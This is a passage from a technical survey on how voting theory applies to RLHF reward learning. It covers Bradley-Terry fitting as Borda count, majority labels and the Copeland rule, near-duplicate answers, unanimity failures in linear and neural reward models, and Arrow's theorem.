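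Consulting thousands of simulations for every question would be slow, so a faster model predicts their answers and the system runs only the k it selects. Kraiczy and colleagues represent views and answers as directions, and a person's reward from an answer is the cosine of the angle between that person's view and the answer. If the real people behind a group of simulations are all within 10° of some answer, and the simulations and predictions have no errors, the rule guarantees the group its share of answers within 10° of at least one member. If the simulations are up to 10° off and the predictions up to 5° off, the 10° limit loosens to 10 + 2×10 + 4×5 = 50°, and the guaranteed reward falls from 0.98 to 0.64.

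In tests on political questions and personal advice, the method represented groups proportionally more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did for every k from 3 to 10, though it succeeded less often as k grew. The tests measured how well the chosen answers represented the simulated people, so they don't show how well the answers represented the real ones.

### Changing only the rule

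Few experiments keep the raters, ballots and training method fixed and change only the aggregation rule. Ali and colleagues come closest. They had about three ratings for each of 1,761 answers. They used direct preference optimization to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Change in toxicity score |
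|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. But the methods also leave different amounts of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, while requiring full agreement leaves about 260 answers, because raters disagreed on about 85% of all answers. Comparing averaging with majority vote is more informative because both produce at most one rating per answer, though three raters using a five-point scale will often have no majority. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a rule represents the raters better, because some of them may have wanted a less cautious model.

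Other comparisons change more than the voting rule. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method combining Borda count with pairwise majorities gave better rankings than random pair sampling when labels were nearly unlimited, but the method also changed which pairs people compared. Experiments with Nash learning from human feedback also replace the training method. Sana and colleagues used six aggregation methods, but only to rank their models after training.

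Freedman's experiment does isolate the voting rule, though it applies the rule at answer time and uses invented jurors. Freedman wrote moral profiles for people of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and drew 200 juries of 30 from them for each setting. The table shows which numbered answer won most often with juries drawn from all three centuries, and the share of draws it won. Plurality picks the answer with the most first-place votes, and Copeland's method picks the one that wins the most pairwise majority votes.

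| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 (55%) | 6 (67%) | 8 (66%) | 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | 4 (47%) | 4 (41%) | 6 (70%) | 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 3 (63%) | 3 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 3 (81%) |

The most frequent winner depended on the voting rule for two of the three questions. When all the jurors came from the same century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the jury draws, so a different random jury from the same population would often have chosen a different answer.

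## Which voting rule standard reward learning follows

Theorists have proved that the standard method of fitting a reward model, which uses the Bradley-Terry model, ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count when rewards are unrestricted and the population's preferences are fully known. This theorem is the strongest evidence that voting theory is useful in AI training, because it describes how an existing method handles disagreement and predicts when the result will go against a majority.

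With only two answers, the best fit always gives the higher reward to the one the majority prefers, as *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out. The difficulty starts with a third answer. Because each answer has only one reward, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Raters' preferences need not add up in this way, and when they don't, the fit can't match them on every pair.

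### The theorem and its proof

Take a single prompt and a finite set of answers. Suppose the developer knows the share of the population that prefers y to z, written P(y ≻ z), for every pair. Suppose also that raters compare every pair equally often and that each answer can receive any reward, whatever the others receive. The loss is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

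Raising the reward of y a little changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

Each bracket is the model's predicted share for y against z, minus the true share. At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left-hand side is y's Borda score, with shares of raters in place of numbers of raters, and the right-hand side is the score the model predicts. The best fit therefore gets every answer's total right, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

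To show that a higher total means a higher reward, we add ½, which equals σ(r(y) − r(y)), to both sides. The right-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

### A majority that loses

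In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

- Red beats green on all five rankings and blue on two, for 7 pairwise wins.
- Blue beats red on three rankings and green on three, for 6.
- Green beats blue on two rankings and red on none, for 2.

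Red wins under Borda count, although three of the five people put blue first. Solving the equations above gives red a reward of 1.55, blue 1.24 and green 0. The model's predictions show where the error falls:

| Pair | True share preferring the first colour | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two shares add up to 1.4 in both columns, and blue's add up to 1.2. To match these totals, the model has to predict that most people prefer red to blue, which is false.

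The last step of training can turn this small error into a large one. If the starting model outputs each colour equally often and β is 1, the trained model outputs red 51% of the time and blue 38%. If β is 0.1, it outputs red about 95% of the time.

### From tournaments to RLHF

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between actual and predicted totals to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a method for calculating tournament results in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the pairwise shares came from a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption the result is harmless, because the rewards, the Borda scores and the majority votes all give the same ranking. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form,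 in a paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's method.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF. They studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is unavailable to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. The theorem covers both cases, so a reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels in effect combines the two criteria by Borda count.

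Much of the mathematics behind standard reward learning came from statistics and from methods for ranking players. Voting theory added the finding that reward learning follows Borda count, a rule that theorists have studied since the eighteenth century and whose faults they know well.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theorem in a simulation, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so the average value of every option equalled its number. An option at 0.9 has a higher average value than one at 0.79, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 wins 89%. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average values.

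Real reward models are further from the theorem's assumptions because they have to generalise from a sparse sample of comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) notes that a reward model restricted to weighted sums of fixed features cannot reproduce Borda count in general. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that restricted models, including some more flexible than weighted sums, can even violate unanimity. The theorem is best read as describing the loss function's target, from which a particular reward model may depart.

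### Whether red should win

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find red's victory counterintuitive and argue that an option most people rank first should win. But one argument for red is that everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count tends to favour compromises that no group strongly opposes over answers with narrower but more intense support. A developer may want such compromises from a model that gives everyone the same answer. Critics reply that the rule rewards blandness, since an answer everybody finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that many people love and others dislike.

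Borda count also satisfies unanimity when rewards are unrestricted. If every rater prefers y to z, then any rater who prefers z to some third answer also prefers y to that answer. So y does at least as well as z against every other answer, and it beats z directly.

The disagreement about red depends largely on what green is. The two people who prefer red to blue place green in between, which suggests they see a wide gap between red and blue. The three who prefer blue place red immediately after it, which suggests they see a narrow one. Borda count treats these positions as evidence of how strongly people feel, and by that measure red does less harm. But if green is only a slightly different shade of red, its position between red and blue is almost no evidence of the size of the gap. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two, although nobody's opinion of red or blue has changed.

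Even with a genuinely different third option, position can be a poor guide to strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks answers by their average value to raters if raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. Normally distributed differences would qualify. They also construct a case where the two rankings differ:

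| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.5 |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. B still wins under Borda count, because 90% of raters prefer it to C. A developer could not defend this result by appealing to the majority or the average, since A is ahead on both.

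Their other example is a weaker argument against Borda count in particular. A college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which harms low-income students far more than it benefits the rest. But a simple majority vote on whether to mention the grants would have had the same result.

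### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers sometimes collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule that reward learning follows. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems have done this, treating the minority's labels as noise.

In the proof, majority labels replace the share P(y ≻ z) with 1 if most raters prefer y and with 0 if most prefer z. The left-hand side of the equation then counts the majority contests that y wins, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The reward model therefore ranks answers by the Copeland rule, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule because it wins every contest.

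With all-or-nothing labels, blue may win every comparison in the data. Raising its reward then always lowers the loss, so no finite reward is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(y)². The penalty adds λr(y) to the right-hand side of the equation. This term also rises with y's reward, so the link between rewards and scores still holds.

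Like the jury labels described earlier, the Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority. In the cycle among the 23 voters, each answer wins one contest, so a reward model trained on majority labels would give all three the same reward. Training would then leave their relative probabilities the same as in the starting model. Borda count, which uses the margins, puts C first.

Small juries produce something in between. Imagine a large population divided in the same proportions as the five people choosing colours, with a new random jury for each comparison. Three-person juries prefer blue to red 64.8% of the time, and the totals are 1.35 for red and 1.30 for blue. Five-person juries prefer blue 68.3% of the time, which gives red 1.32 and blue 1.37. Adding two jurors changes the winner from red, the compromise, to blue, the majority's favourite, although the population's opinions stay the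 same. A developer who chooses a jury size for cost and accuracy can therefore also change which option wins.

When each comparison has a single label, the two training objectives coincide. Xiao and colleagues prove that in that case reward learning agrees with the majorities in the recorded labels, under assumptions that may not hold in practice.

Developers who have only pairwise data can use rules other than Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count is the only rule based on points for each position that can be calculated from pairwise shares alone. Plurality, for example, counts first places, which pairwise shares don't determine. Suppose one rater ranks B, A, C and another ranks C, A, B. Every pair is tied, and A has no first places. If they instead rank A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair is still tied, but B has no first places. The Copeland rule doesn't use positions,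 so a developer who has recorded how many raters preferred each answer in each pair can switch to it without collecting new labels.

### Near-duplicate answers

Voting theorists call options "clones" if they are so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Conitzer and colleagues warned that clones might distort reward learning, because chatbots produce many similar answers and Borda count is sensitive to clones.

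Suppose three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. The developer then adds B′, a slightly worse version of B that every rater ranks just below B. A beats B and B′ on three rankings each, for 6 wins. B beats A on two rankings and B′ on all five, for 7 wins. B′ beats only A, on two rankings, for 2 wins. B now comes first, though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The colour example has the same totals, with green just below red on every ranking.

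Overturning a larger majority takes more copies, but not many more. If a share p of raters prefers A to B and everyone ranks the added copies just below B, then B overtakes A once the number of copies exceeds (2p − 1)/(1 − p). That takes one copy when 60% of raters prefer A, three when 75% do and nine when 90% do. Anyone who can add answers to the comparison set could therefore change the winner without changing any rater's preferences.

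In that example, B gains because the raters agree that B′ is worse. If they were evenly split between B and B′, A would stay ahead. But with three or more substantially different answers, adding a clone can change the winner even when voters are evenly split between the clone and the original. Among the 23 voters, C beat B under Borda count by 25 points to 24. If a second version of C is added and the voters are evenly split between the two versions, B gains 13 points from voters who prefer it to the new version, while C gains only 11.5. B now wins by 37 points to 36.5.

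Both effects occur because a Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents the developer included. In RLHF, those opponents usually come from a language model. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, each of which can be worded in many ways. Ten samples might contain seven paraphrases of one piece of advice and three of another. That split depends more on the model and the developer's filters than on what the raters want. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

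### Reweighting the loss

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that adding an answer close enough to an existing one should barely change any of a reward model's existing rewards, and that the two similar answers should get almost the same reward. They prove that the standard method, with its usual penalty on large rewards, does not meet this requirement.

Their remedy gives each answer a weight. They represent answers as points in a space and assign each location in the space to the nearest sampled answer. An answer's weight is the share of the space assigned to it. The loss for a comparison between y and z is then multiplied by both weights:

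$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Suppose the sampled answers lie at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9,1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, so the other two answers lose only a little.

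The new reward model ranks answers by a weighted win rate, in which beating an answer from a crowded region counts for less. Among the 23 voters, C again leads 25 to 24 if its two versions share its original weight. The weighted method is the same as the standard one when the sampled answers are spread evenly over the space. Procaccia and colleagues also interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of the loss if raters had compared every possible answer, which gives a principled way to decide which opponents should count.

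They tested the weighted method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, those focused on art did. Under the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The test shows that near-duplicates can change the outcome when a language model writes the answers, but the researchers created the imbalance themselves and say the test does not show how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice a generated answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers before applying the weights.

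The guarantee also requires raters' choices to change gradually as answers change, so two nearly identical answers should split raters almost evenly. The example with B′ breaks this assumption because all five raters prefer B to B′, however similar the two are. If A gets half the weight and the two versions of B get a quarter each, B's weighted win rate is 0.575 and A's is 0.55, counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. B still comes first, so the weighting does not fix the problem in this example.

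Whether raters' choices change gradually depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that related texts lie close together. An embedding could place two answers about a medicine side by side because they differ only in the dose, even if one is safe and the other dangerous. The weighted loss would then treat them as near-duplicates. It could also give a large weight to an eccentric answer because nothing else lies near it. Halpern and colleagues say the method holds only relative to a chosen geometry. The developer no longer has to find every duplicate but must decide which differences between answers matter, and raters may disagree about that too.

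## Axioms when the reward must score unseen answers

Reward learning matches Borda count only when each answer's reward can be set independently. In practice, a reward model must also score new answers, so it calculates rewards from features that answers share, and changing one answer's reward changes others too. This can violate even the unanimity axiom, with the model ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers.

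### From full ballots to sparse comparisons

Dai and Fleisig set out how the two settings differ:

| | Election | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Unlimited prompts and answers, of which raters see a sample |
| Input | A fixed set of voters, who often rank everything | Raters who may not represent the population and who each compare a few pairs |
| Output | One winner or a few | A score for any answer, including new ones |
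| Test | Axioms or distortion | Accuracy or policy performance on all possible prompts and answers |

The paper then rewrites three axioms for rewards that must score unseen answers. Each answer is represented by a list of features, a, and rater i values it at θᵢ·a, the sum of those features weighted by θᵢ, the rater's weights. The learned reward is f, and differences smaller than ε are too small to matter.

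- **Unanimity:** if every rater values a above a′ by more than ε, then f(a) must exceed f(a′) by more than ε.
- **Condorcet consistency:** the same must hold if raters value a above a′ by more than ε on average.
- **Consistency:** the same must hold if the rule gives that result for every sufficiently large group of raters.

Unlike the classical axioms, these versions cover answers and raters outside the training data. But the new Condorcet consistency concerns average welfare rather than majorities, although Dai and Fleisig say the average captures the idea of majority preference. In the earlier example, 51 raters slightly preferred A and 49 strongly preferred B. A wins the majority vote, but B's average value is 0.44 higher, so the rewritten axiom requires B to score higher. Comparisons alone can't check whether this requirement is met.

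Dai and Fleisig drop the axiom that an option most voters rank first must win, because a reward model does not pick a single winner. They also consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many answers and the output is a score.

Other work applies axioms to the policy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines unanimity to mean that if every rater ranks y above y′, the policy must give y at least as much probability. Standard training can violate this even with a perfect reward model. For example, if the starting model produces y′ ten times as often as y, y's reward is 1 higher and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of y over y′ by 2.7, so the policy still produces y′ almost four times as often. Halpern and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee for the ideal solution, which is that the answer with the higher reward gains more relative to its original probability.

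### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied the effect of shared features in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. In their model, called linear social choice, the developer knows each answer's features, and every allowed reward is a weighted sum of them. Raters also rank answers by weighted sums of these features, but the developer doesn't know their weights. This corresponds to building a reward model by taking the features from a language model and fitting only a final layer that combines them. In many systems the features also change during training, so the paper treats the linear model as a convenient special case.

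The restriction rules out many rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers and one feature, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Of the six possible rankings, a linear reward can produce only two, from lowest to highest feature value or the reverse. A voting rule may therefore choose a ranking that the reward model cannot produce.

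The main theorem concerns training methods that minimise a total loss over all the raters' comparisons:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{y\neq z} n_{y\succ z}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(z)-r_\theta(y)\big)$$

Here n is the number of raters who prefer y to z, and ℓ depends on how far the rejected answer's reward exceeds the preferred one's. Ge and colleagues prove that, for any ℓ that meets two conditions, there are answers and raters for which training reverses a unanimous preference. First, ℓ must not be at its minimum when the two rewards are equal. Second, ℓ must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The common losses (Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential) meet both conditions.

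Pairwise majority consistency is also violated in the same cases. When all the majority preferences fit together into one ranking that the model can express, this axiom requires the rule to return that ranking.

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not help, because the theorem already assumes that everyone ranks every answer. The theorem proves that bad cases exist but does not show that they are common. Nasipuri and colleagues point out an incorrect parameter value in the proof, but correcting it does not change the theorem.

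### A reversal with three raters

The proof uses six answers, but four are enough to show what happens. Suppose the features are bluntness and practical detail, both measured relative to answer C. Two raters give bluntness a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 2. The third gives bluntness a weight of −1 and detail a weight of 0.

| Answer | Bluntness, detail | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Learned reward |
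|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0012 |

All three raters prefer C′ to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C′ last because of the other comparisons. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Fitted separately, each pair would have a reward gap of 0.69. But one gap must equal the sum of the other two, so all three can't be 0.69. The best fit has gaps of 0.87, 0.33 and 0.54.

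A and B differ only in bluntness, so bluntness gets a weight of 0.33. B and C differ by one unit of each feature, which leaves 0.21 for detail. With these weights, C′ loses more reward by being less blunt than it gains by being more detailed. To rank C′ above C, training would have to give detail the larger weight, which would worsen the fit on the disputed pairs. This would improve the fit on C and C′ by almost nothing, because they are so similar that their rewards are nearly equal under any reasonable weights.

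The reversal is also very small, shifting the odds between C and C′ by only about 1% even with β at 0.1. If C′ differed from C by more than about 0.026 on each feature, the fit would rank the two correctly. The mistake would not violate Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity if ε were, say, 0.05, because no rater values C′ more than 0.01 above C.

But this excuse depends on the scale of the raters' weights, which can't be inferred from their comparisons. Multiplying all the weights by 100 would leave the raters' rankings and the learned rewards unchanged, yet each rater would value C′ one point above C. Answers with similar features can also differ in ways that matter, as in the earlier example of a medicine's dose. Halpern and colleagues study unanimity, though they don't expect it to be common, because a method that violates it disregards the strongest possible agreement and does worse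 than every standard voting rule.

### A rule built to satisfy the axioms

Many developers already use majority labels. Ge and colleagues show that training on these labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but they also prove that in linear social choice, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity.

The proof uses nine answers with four features. Eight of the answers have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the ninth has 0.2 on all four. The ninth beats every other answer in a majority vote, but no weights can put it first. Its reward is at most four-fifths of the largest weight (ignoring signs), while one of the other eight has a reward equal to that weight. The rule must therefore rank some other answer above the ninth. Whichever answer that is, five raters could produce the same majorities while all preferring the ninth to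 it. A rule that uses only the majorities would still rank that answer above the ninth, against the preference of all five raters.

A proposed rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality also takes unanimous preferences into account. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the remaining answer that wins the most majority contests, as long as some set of weights produces a ranking that places the answer there, keeps the positions already filled and respects every unanimous preference. If no weights do, it tries the answer with the next most wins.

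This rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks first any answer that a majority of raters rank first, and a winning answer still wins if a rater moves it up. But it fails separability, so two groups of raters that each produce the same ranking may produce a different one when combined.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, but the rule may need m(m+1)/2 checks for m answers. That is 55 checks for ten answers and about 500,000 for a thousand. The rule needs only the unanimous preferences and the direction of each majority, not complete rankings, and a developer could estimate those preferences and majorities from a sample.

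In the three-rater example, the rule ranks the answers A, B, C′, C. This corrects the reversal, but it matches the ranking of raters 1 and 2 exactly, so rater 3 has no influence. A developer who adopts the rule to satisfy unanimity also gets a strong form of majority rule.

### Richer models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible than a linear one. It can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters. Two features and three raters are enough in both cases, but the counterexamples grow with the model. For polynomials of degree d they use d(d+1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So for each model size some dataset causes a reversal, but a larger model may handle that dataset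 correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

They explain the failure by a limit on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction produces a high loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Training then puts this limited weight where it reduces the loss most, on directions that many comparisons share and on pairs whose features differ greatly, so a unanimous preference between two similar answers gets little weight.

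One approach is to change the data and keep the usual training method. Hollender and Kraiczy treat the difference between two answers' features as a direction. Their version of unanimity requires the reward to rise in every direction that all raters favour, even if the data contains no comparison in that direction. They prove that linear rewards trained with Bradley-Terry or similar losses satisfy this if the feature differences in the data cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two raters have different priorities.

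A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before calculating the loss. In the three-rater example, rescaling alone puts C′ above C. Even coverage is harder to achieve because the developer may have to reweight comparisons or collect new ones. The paper leaves open how many comparisons a real system would need. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data.

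### Measuring the shortfall

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. They add an adjustment, which they call slack, to each answer's reward:

$$r(y)=\theta\cdot x_y+s_y$$

A single linear program minimizes the total slack needed for every unanimous preference to hold by at least a set margin. It also enforces the majority preferences, except for some that it drops to break cycles. Unlike the Copeland-based rule, this method doesn't assume that raters rank answers by weighted sums.

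Slack is useful for diagnosis, but a new answer has no slack, so only the weights can score it. A second version of the program therefore also penalises the weights for preferences they fail to reproduce without slack. In the test data, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements about a topic. The test combined 500 questions and used 768 features. A linear Bradley-Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences, compared with 0.44% and 1.72% for the new method's weights.

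These figures overstate what a developer would gain, because they count reversals among the same preferences that the program was fitted to. With at most 3,000 pairs and 768 weights, a close fit is weak evidence of how the reward would rank new answers. The total slack is more informative. The first program needed about 0.002, whereas it would have needed at most 0.02 with every weight at zero. On this dataset, a linear reward came fairly close to satisfying the axioms.

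More features would bring a reward model closer to raters' preferences, but they can also expose conflicts that a simpler model hides. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into a part from features that fail to distinguish answers and a part from preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. Suppose that, among three answers, two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the model has to predict an even split between them. With better features, the model can distinguish all three, but no set of scores can reproduce the majority preferences because they form a cycle.

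In this example the total loss is the same in both cases, since the best fit predicts 50% for every pair. In general, a model doesn't have to use every feature, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring function, adding features can't worsen its best fit. In experiments, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features, which probably reflects the limits of finite data and training. The features matter for the choice of axioms because they partly determine whether a majority cycle appears, and pairwise majority consistency no longer applies when one does.

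### Losses that imitate other voting rules

A developer can also replace the loss itself. An and colleagues propose one based on the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the raters' pairwise preferences. If Δ is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, the loss is

$$\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$$

When τ is small, the loss on each pair is close to 0 if the pair is in the right order and close to 1 if it isn't, so the total approximately counts disagreements. The theorem about reversals doesn't cover this loss because it is not convex. But Ge and colleagues show separately that the Kemeny rule can violate unanimity when it is restricted to linear rewards, although An and colleagues list the rule as satisfying the axiom.

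The Kemeny loss is also harder to train with. If the preferred answer scores 5 points below the other and τ is 1, the gradient correcting the gap has a magnitude of 0.99 under the Bradley-Terry loss but only 0.007 under the Kemeny loss. A model that starts badly wrong about a pair may therefore stay wrong.

Their other loss is meant to imitate the Copeland rule. It uses a score that levels off as the reward gap grows, plus a small penalty on large gaps. An and colleagues prove that it matches the majority on each pair considered alone. But when the penalty is very small and the loss covers all pairs equally, the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest disagreements, again has the lowest total loss. This ranking can differ from Copeland's when majorities form a cycle. Their experiments used synthetic preferences over five to nine options, each with its own free reward, so they didn't test how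 either loss performs on unseen answers.

### Which axioms carry over

The unanimity axiom exposed a weakness in standard training that a developer who checks only average accuracy could easily miss, and it led to specific remedies. But its classical version covers only a fixed list of answers. In the three-rater example, weights of 1 and 2 rank the answers A, B, C′, C, and so do weights of 1 and 100. An unseen answer with a bluntness of 5 and no detail would rank first under the first set of weights but third, below A and B, under the second. Both sets satisfy every axiom on the original four answers. The Copeland-based rule specifies only the ranking of those four, so it doesn't determine which weights to use.

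For linear rewards, a developer who knows each rater's weights can easily satisfy a version of unanimity that covers every possible answer. Averaging the weights is enough, because if every rater scores one answer above another, it also scores higher under the average weights. In the example, the average weights are 0.33 for bluntness and 1.33 for detail, which puts C′ above C. The developer would have to estimate each rater's weights, as Freedman's pipeline does, and also choose their scale. Doubling one rater's weights doubles that rater's influence, but any positive scale satisfies unanimity, so the axiom doesn't determine which scale to use.

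Pairwise majority consistency is a more doubtful requirement for a reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy consider raters split between two directions. If the comparisons are evenly spread, the axiom makes the reward follow the first direction entirely when 51% of raters favour it, and the second entirely when only 49% favour the first. A developer may reasonably prefer a reward that moves gradually between the two, and would then have no reason to reject a method for failing the axiom.

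Unanimity also becomes less relevant as the number of raters grows. If each rater independently has a 99% chance of preferring y to z, three raters all agree 97% of the time, but a thousand raters do so only about once in 23,000 comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the axiom mainly to systems like constitutional AI, with a few written principles as the voters. In such a system, the axiom requires that an answer that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another get a higher reward.

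In a large pool of raters, an axiom protecting any preference that 95% of them share would apply far more often than one that requires unanimity. But it would be a new and stronger requirement, and even a reward model that can score each answer independently would violate it. By the earlier formula for clones, adding 19 slightly worse copies of the less popular answer is enough to put that answer ahead of the one 95% of raters prefer.

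## Impossibility theorems and the trade-offs they set

Arrow's theorem of 1951 is the best-known proof that reasonable axioms can conflict. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used it to argue that there is no unique voting rule for RLHF, and used a later theorem about individual rights to argue that RLHF cannot align an AI model with everyone. Conitzer and colleagues draw a milder lesson from Arrow's theorem. They think a rule that works from rankings must let other options affect how it ranks any two, because the alternatives are rules that create dictators, oligarchies or vetoes.

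### A cycle among three answers

Mishra's argument starts from raters who rank three answers as follows:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 45% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Majorities prefer answer 1 to answer 2 (55 to 45), answer 2 to answer 3 (75 to 25), and answer 3 to answer 1 (70 to 30), so the majority preferences form a cycle.

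Mishra uses the profile to show that voting rules disagree. They do, but Mishra mixes up the results, reporting that plurality chooses answer 1 and a majority rule chooses answer 2. In fact, answer 2 wins under plurality, with 45% of first-place votes. Answer 1 wins under instant runoff, which eliminates answer 3 and transfers its 25% to answer 1. Borda count and ranked pairs both choose answer 2.

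If answer 3 were not on the list, answer 1 would beat answer 2 by 55 to 45. A rule that compared each pair separately and always followed the majority would therefore produce the cycle. A rule that returns a ranking must either overrule the majority on some pair, even when only those two answers are compared, or let the third answer affect how the other two are ranked.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow showed that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on an aggregation rule:

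- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no voter's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other voters want.

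With three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, assumes a rule that meets the first four and then finds its dictator:

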